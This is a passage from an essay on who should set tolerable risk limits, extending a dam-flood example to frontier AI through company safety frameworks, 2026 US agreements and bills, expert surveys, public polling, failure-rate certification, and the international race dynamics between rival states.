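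Consulting rival AI models is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The four World Cup forecasters came from competing companies, yet they usually agreed, and none was more accurate than the betting market. Adding more systems can also make the combined forecast less accurate. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems finished about 12 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of the ten best nearly matched them. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that regulators of AI companies use several models that forecast independently. For the dam, a second adviser would be most useful if it used different data and a different rainfall model, not just a different company's software.

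Publishing the assumptions would help more. The adviser should report both 0.3 and 0.8 per cent, explain the assumption behind each, and state that the answer changes when the wet assumption gets 40 per cent of the weight. Residents could then ask hydrologists about the one disagreement that affects the answer. They would still depend on the adviser to disclose everything important, so an engineer of their choice should be able to inspect the data and find the broken gauge.

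The residents could also set a limit they can observe, like the cap on chlorine at the chemical plant. For example, they could require the owner to keep the water at least three metres below the top of the dam every winter. The engineers who chose that level would still rely on the same rainfall assumptions, but they would do so once, in public, and the owner couldn't later change the result by switching models.

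A right to demand a rerun gives residents the most power if they can choose the assumptions and the council has to publish the result. The owner would need the same right, and might keep changing the assumptions until the estimate fell below 0.5 per cent. To prevent this, each side could name its assumptions before seeing any results, and the council could publish every run.

Even an honest rerun would probably produce 0.3 and 0.8 per cent again. So before they see the estimates, the residents also need to decide what happens if some defensible estimates are above the limit and others are below it. A town that fears floods more than higher water bills might make the owner widen the spillway if any defensible estimate is above 0.5 per cent. A town that would have to pay for the work might require it only if the equally weighted average of the estimates is above the limit. Here that average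 is 0.55 per cent, so either rule would require the work.

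## Who should set the limit for the risks of AI itself?

Residents below a dam can vote on a flood limit because everyone knows roughly which streets would flood. Some AI risks are also local, such as a driverless car braking too late and hitting someone on the road. But an AI system that helped a terrorist build a biological weapon, or that escaped its developers' control, could kill people on any continent, including people who had never used a computer. A handful of companies decide how much of this risk to run, although everyone alive bears it.

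### Limits that companies write for themselves

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, documents in which a company describes the dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, graded all twelve against 65 criteria borrowed partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

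No company had stated a limit with both a severity and a probability, as the Canvey Island rule does (50 deaths, one in 5,000 a year). OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for losing control of a model.

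No company explained how it chose its tolerance either, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind earned 10 per cent for drawing on research and industry forums. The grades are based on documents, so a company that consulted people without writing it down would have lost marks unfairly. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework that came third. Even so, people outside a company can't contest a limit it hasn't published.

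OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their risks relative to their competitors'. If a rival had already built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. But every other company can reason the same way. Suppose the public would accept a total risk of one in 10,000 a year, and ten companies pose equal and independent risks. Each may then pose a risk of only about one in 100,000 a year. A company won't arrive at that limit by comparing itself with the most reckless of the other nine.

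The law mostly holds companies to limits they set themselves. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's law, SB 53, makes large developers publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's implementation of the law to influence AI governance well beyond the state. But a regulator who can only enforce the limit a company chose is in a much weaker position than HSE, especially when that limit is too vague to be clearly violated.

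Technical standards don't fill the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address systems built for narrow tasks.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise within hours. By late November, both companies had announced arrangements with evaluators.

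OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had said how it would enforce them.

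Its model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that self-regulation works for brokers only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. The AI companies' version would have no such overseer.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and mentions possible future laws. Amodei described the accord as only a start.

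The government has since become more demanding. By early December, a White House task force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the strictest of these bills, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and could cap how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

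Auditors can find out whether a company keeps its promises, but they can't make those promises adequate. Under the autumn agreements, they would still judge companies against limits written by the industry. The bills would instead let officials set the limits. Those officials would answer to American voters, though most of the people at risk live outside the United States.

### One in a hundred, for everyone

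If an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, each person faces a one in 100 chance of dying from it. If that risk fell within a single year, it would be a hundred times the maximum HSE tolerates for members of the public. The solitary rock climber runs about the same yearly risk, but by choice.

The comparison depends heavily on how long the danger lasts.

| Period over which the 1 per cent risk is spread | Yearly risk to each person | Compared with the UK limit for the public |
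|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 100 | 100 times as high |
| 10 years | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 times as high |
| 100 years | About 1 in 10,000 | About the same |

A limit on each person's risk takes no account of how many people would die together, so the last row does not show that a 1 per cent chance of extinction is tolerable if it is spread over a century. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 per cent or more if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in damage. Few people would accept a 10 per cent chance over five years that AI kills one million people, yet it gives the average person a risk of only about one in 400,000 a year, which is far inside the British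 limit.

The Canvey Island rule does take account of how many people would die together, but it doesn't work for extinction either. It allows an expected 0.01 deaths a year. An accident that would kill eight billion people could therefore happen no more than once in 800 billion years. Asteroids alone probably pose a greater risk than that, and nobody could show that an AI system met such a standard. Existing limits can show that a 1 per cent risk in one year is far above what governments allow elsewhere, but they can't show what the limit for AI should be.

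The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the gamble itself, because the companies are staking everyone's lives and most people never agreed to it. His objection would still stand if the decision-makers had to share the danger, as Taleb and Sandis recommend. An AI executive already shares it, because he would die along with everyone else. But he also stands to gain a fortune and a place in history, unlike a farmer in Malawi who faces the same one in 100 chance of dying.

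Nor could the companies simply ask for everyone's consent, since among eight billion people somebody would always refuse.

### The people who can't wait

Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI and for people's freedom to use it. The general principle is hard to dispute, since governments permit cars, vaccines and chemical plants, all of which sometimes kill people. But it doesn't set a limit on the risk. "Bad things" could mean a few more successful frauds or a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and Altman's company would profit from the technology in either case.

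Some of the people with the most to gain from AI are patients rather than shareholders. Suppose a woman has a disease with a 50 per cent chance of killing her. A new AI system would halve that chance by finding a treatment, but would also expose everyone to a 1 per cent chance of death. Her own chance of dying would fall to about 26 per cent, while her healthy neighbour's would rise from almost nothing to 1 per cent. Both could be well informed and still disagree about whether to build the system. The patients who wanted natalizumab back were in a similar position to hers, except that the drug's risk of brain infection fell only on the people who took it.

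Delay would also harm the world as a whole. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, postponing it for a year would mean three million more deaths. If a year of safety work lowered the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would save eight million lives on average, and the delay would be worth it. If the work lowered the chance only to 0.97 per cent, it would save 2.4 million, fewer than the delay would lose. This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and its percentages are invented. No one knows the real ones, so whoever sets the limit must also decide how to act on guesses.

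### Experts, regulators and everyone else

Most guesses about extinction come from a small group of specialists. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field, argued that this group is unrepresentative of humanity and that many of its members share unusual values. They prize a vast, technologically advanced future, and some of them count failing to reach it as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Anyone who defines catastrophe that way has already taken a position on how bad delay would be. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of people to study these risks and wanted societies to decide democratically which ones to take.

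Surveys of experts give their complaint some support. In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to answer questions about thresholds for advanced AI, meaning points at which a developer must take further precautions, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Of those who named their country, 61 per cent lived in the United States, Britain or France, which together have about 6 per cent of the world's population. But these experts didn't ask for the power to decide alone. The researchers scored their answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

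| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Most of the experts wanted several groups to set thresholds together. Those groups could include the public, whose part might be anything from voting to submitting written comments. The same project also ran a consultation open to anyone who logged in to a website. Forty-five people took part, and at least three of them had already answered the expert survey.

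The experts in the MIT study judged that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, while general-purpose developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, had the most responsibility for dealing with them. That responsibility doesn't mean developers and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. An aircraft maker is responsible for building safe wings, but it doesn't set the acceptable crash rate. The MIT researchers note that passengers are also the vulnerable party in aviation, but compulsory standards, enforcement and liability make up for their lack of control. AI has few such protections so far. One of the experts warned against handing responsibility to the public, who have too little power to reduce the danger and might be blamed for it.

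In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung say that regulators should ultimately set the limit, since companies have a commercial interest in a loose one. The three think estimates of the risk are too unreliable to govern decisions directly, so they suggest that companies state how much risk is too much and use that to choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than a certain amount, and then work out which laboratory skills the model would need to do so.

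In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI, because it would take a great deal of their time and be a poor remedy for the injustices that critics complain about. He would instead make the agencies and officials who already carry out public decisions more democratic. He is surely right about the thousands of ordinary choices in designing a chatbot, because hardly anyone wants to vote on those. But a limit on the chance of a global catastrophe is a single decision, and it matters more than all the others together. His solution also needs an agency with authority over the AI companies, which the United States did not yet have in December 2026, and it offers little to people in countries that have no such companies to regulate.

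### What a yes to regulation leaves out

American polls in 2026 found majority support for stricter AI rules. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A poll by *Transformer*, the newsletter that Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

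The polls are not enough to support Austin's conclusion that the vast majority of people would refuse Altman's trade. Someone who dislikes the noise of a data centre could support the pause without worrying about extinction. The Quinnipiac question does mention a downside, which makes the 86 per cent more impressive, but respondents might have imagined a delay of six months or 20 years.

Nobody can work out a person's risk tolerance from these answers either. Suppose Ann thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and would accept 1 per cent. Bob thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent and would accept 0.01 per cent. Both want tougher rules, although Ann would tolerate a hundred times as much risk as Bob. Carol would accept 1 per cent, like Ann, but she thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent, like Bob, so she sees no need for new rules. A yes means at most that a person thinks the risk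 is above her limit, and a pollster can't tell what that limit is without also asking how large she thinks the risk is.

The researchers who studied multiple sclerosis patients had a better method. A pollster could use it to ask people to choose between an AI system that arrives in 2030 with a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and one that arrives in 2040 with a one in 10,000 chance, then vary the dates and the odds. The answers would be rough, because most people find such small probabilities hard to compare, but they would still be closer to a limit than anything in the 2026 polls.

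Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) gave a representative sample of 488 Germans two scenarios. In one, a chatbot answers legal questions, and in the other, an AI system reads both sides' documents in a dispute and proposes a settlement. Participants described the risks and benefits they foresaw, then explained how they weighed them. A person might, for example, fear biased decisions but welcome cheap advice for people who can't afford a lawyer. The study found that ordinary citizens could identify a broad variety of risks and weigh them in complex ways.

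EU law treats the settlement system as high-risk but not the chatbot, and it doesn't require anyone to consult the public about either. But the chatbot also creates a risk that people can't avoid just by not using it. If a landlord uses AI to prepare his case, his tenant has to respond to that case whether or not she trusts the technology. A regulator could learn from a study like this what the tenant is worried about, but would be free to ignore her concerns.

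### Fixing the failure rate in public

For some AI systems, the public could set a limit on the probability of failure and engineers could test whether the system meets it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set this limit and the conditions under which it applies. Engineers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, and the system would get a certificate if that bound were below the limit. Aviation already works this way, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical functions such as flight control.

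This is the old division between risk management and risk assessment. Its advantage is that everyone sees the limit before the tests begin, so a company can't look at its results and then decide that they are good enough.

The most obvious test is to run the system many times and count the failures. If it never fails in *n* independent trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a car's braking system fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a billion would take about three billion.

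Levy and Perl's tool makes many small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, and each time records the system's confidence score for the wrong answer it rates highest. If these scores follow a bell curve, engineers can estimate how often one would be high enough to cause a mistake, without having to observe a mistake. On small neural networks, the estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

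The residents of Chandler could have used something like this when test cars appeared on their streets. They might have voted to allow one braking failure in a million emergencies and left the testing to engineers. They would have needed a say in the test conditions too, because a car that passes on dry roads in Arizona may do badly in a dust storm.

The method is much less useful for the largest risks. The scores don't always follow a bell curve, and the tool measures random errors, not how often someone trying to misuse the system would succeed. Levy and Perl also cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after trivial changes in wording, so a model could pass one test and fail an almost identical one. Above all, nobody can run 30,000 trials to see how often an AI system wipes out humanity. The public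 can set a limit for a catastrophe that has never happened, but engineers have to rely on modelling and judgment to say whether a system meets it.

### When the loosest limit wins

If all five households beside the chemical plant must agree, the most cautious household sets the limit, but when rival states build AI, the least cautious state does. If one country allows a one in 10,000 chance of global catastrophe and another allows one in 100, people in both countries face a risk of about one in 100. A town can avoid the risk of a nuclear waste store by refusing it, but a country that refuses to build dangerous AI is still exposed to the risk from other countries' AI. Companies and officials in the United States therefore argue that if they slow down, China will win.

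In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the AI race is less hopeless than it looks. They compare it to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and goes after a hare only if he expects the others to do so.

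Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing alone is worth 3, racing against each other is worth 2, and slowing down while the other races is worth 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Slowing is better when *q* is above two-thirds, so each country needs good evidence about what the other is doing, but neither has to be forced to slow down. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and evidence would not help. Landemore and Tang believe that a lead in AI is worth less than a safe shared slowdown, because the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Governments that expect AI to bring lasting military dominance may put the value of racing alone nearer 5.

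Landemore and Tang think that countries would need a witness every side could believe. Evaluators whom American companies bring in, and who apply the companies' own limits, would not reassure the Chinese government. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of companies and governments.

This proposal comes closest of all to matching the people who decide with the people at risk. In an assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot from the world's population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. The people building AI would be under-represented relative to their power, whereas on South Korea's reactor jury the tiny minority were the people who would live beside the reactors. That is fair, but also a weakness, because the Chinese and American governments, which matter most, could ignore a body in which their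 citizens had about a fifth of the seats. Members from countries that punish dissent might not feel free to speak, and no assembly can inspect a data centre without the host country's permission.

An assembly of ordinary people from around the world could still give Washington and Beijing a limit that neither had picked. If Washington proposed one, Beijing would suspect that it was meant to suit American companies, and Washington would be equally suspicious of a Chinese proposal. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most advanced AI in September 2026, which suggests that some governments would listen. Inspectors whom both sides trusted would then have to check that each country was keeping to the limit.
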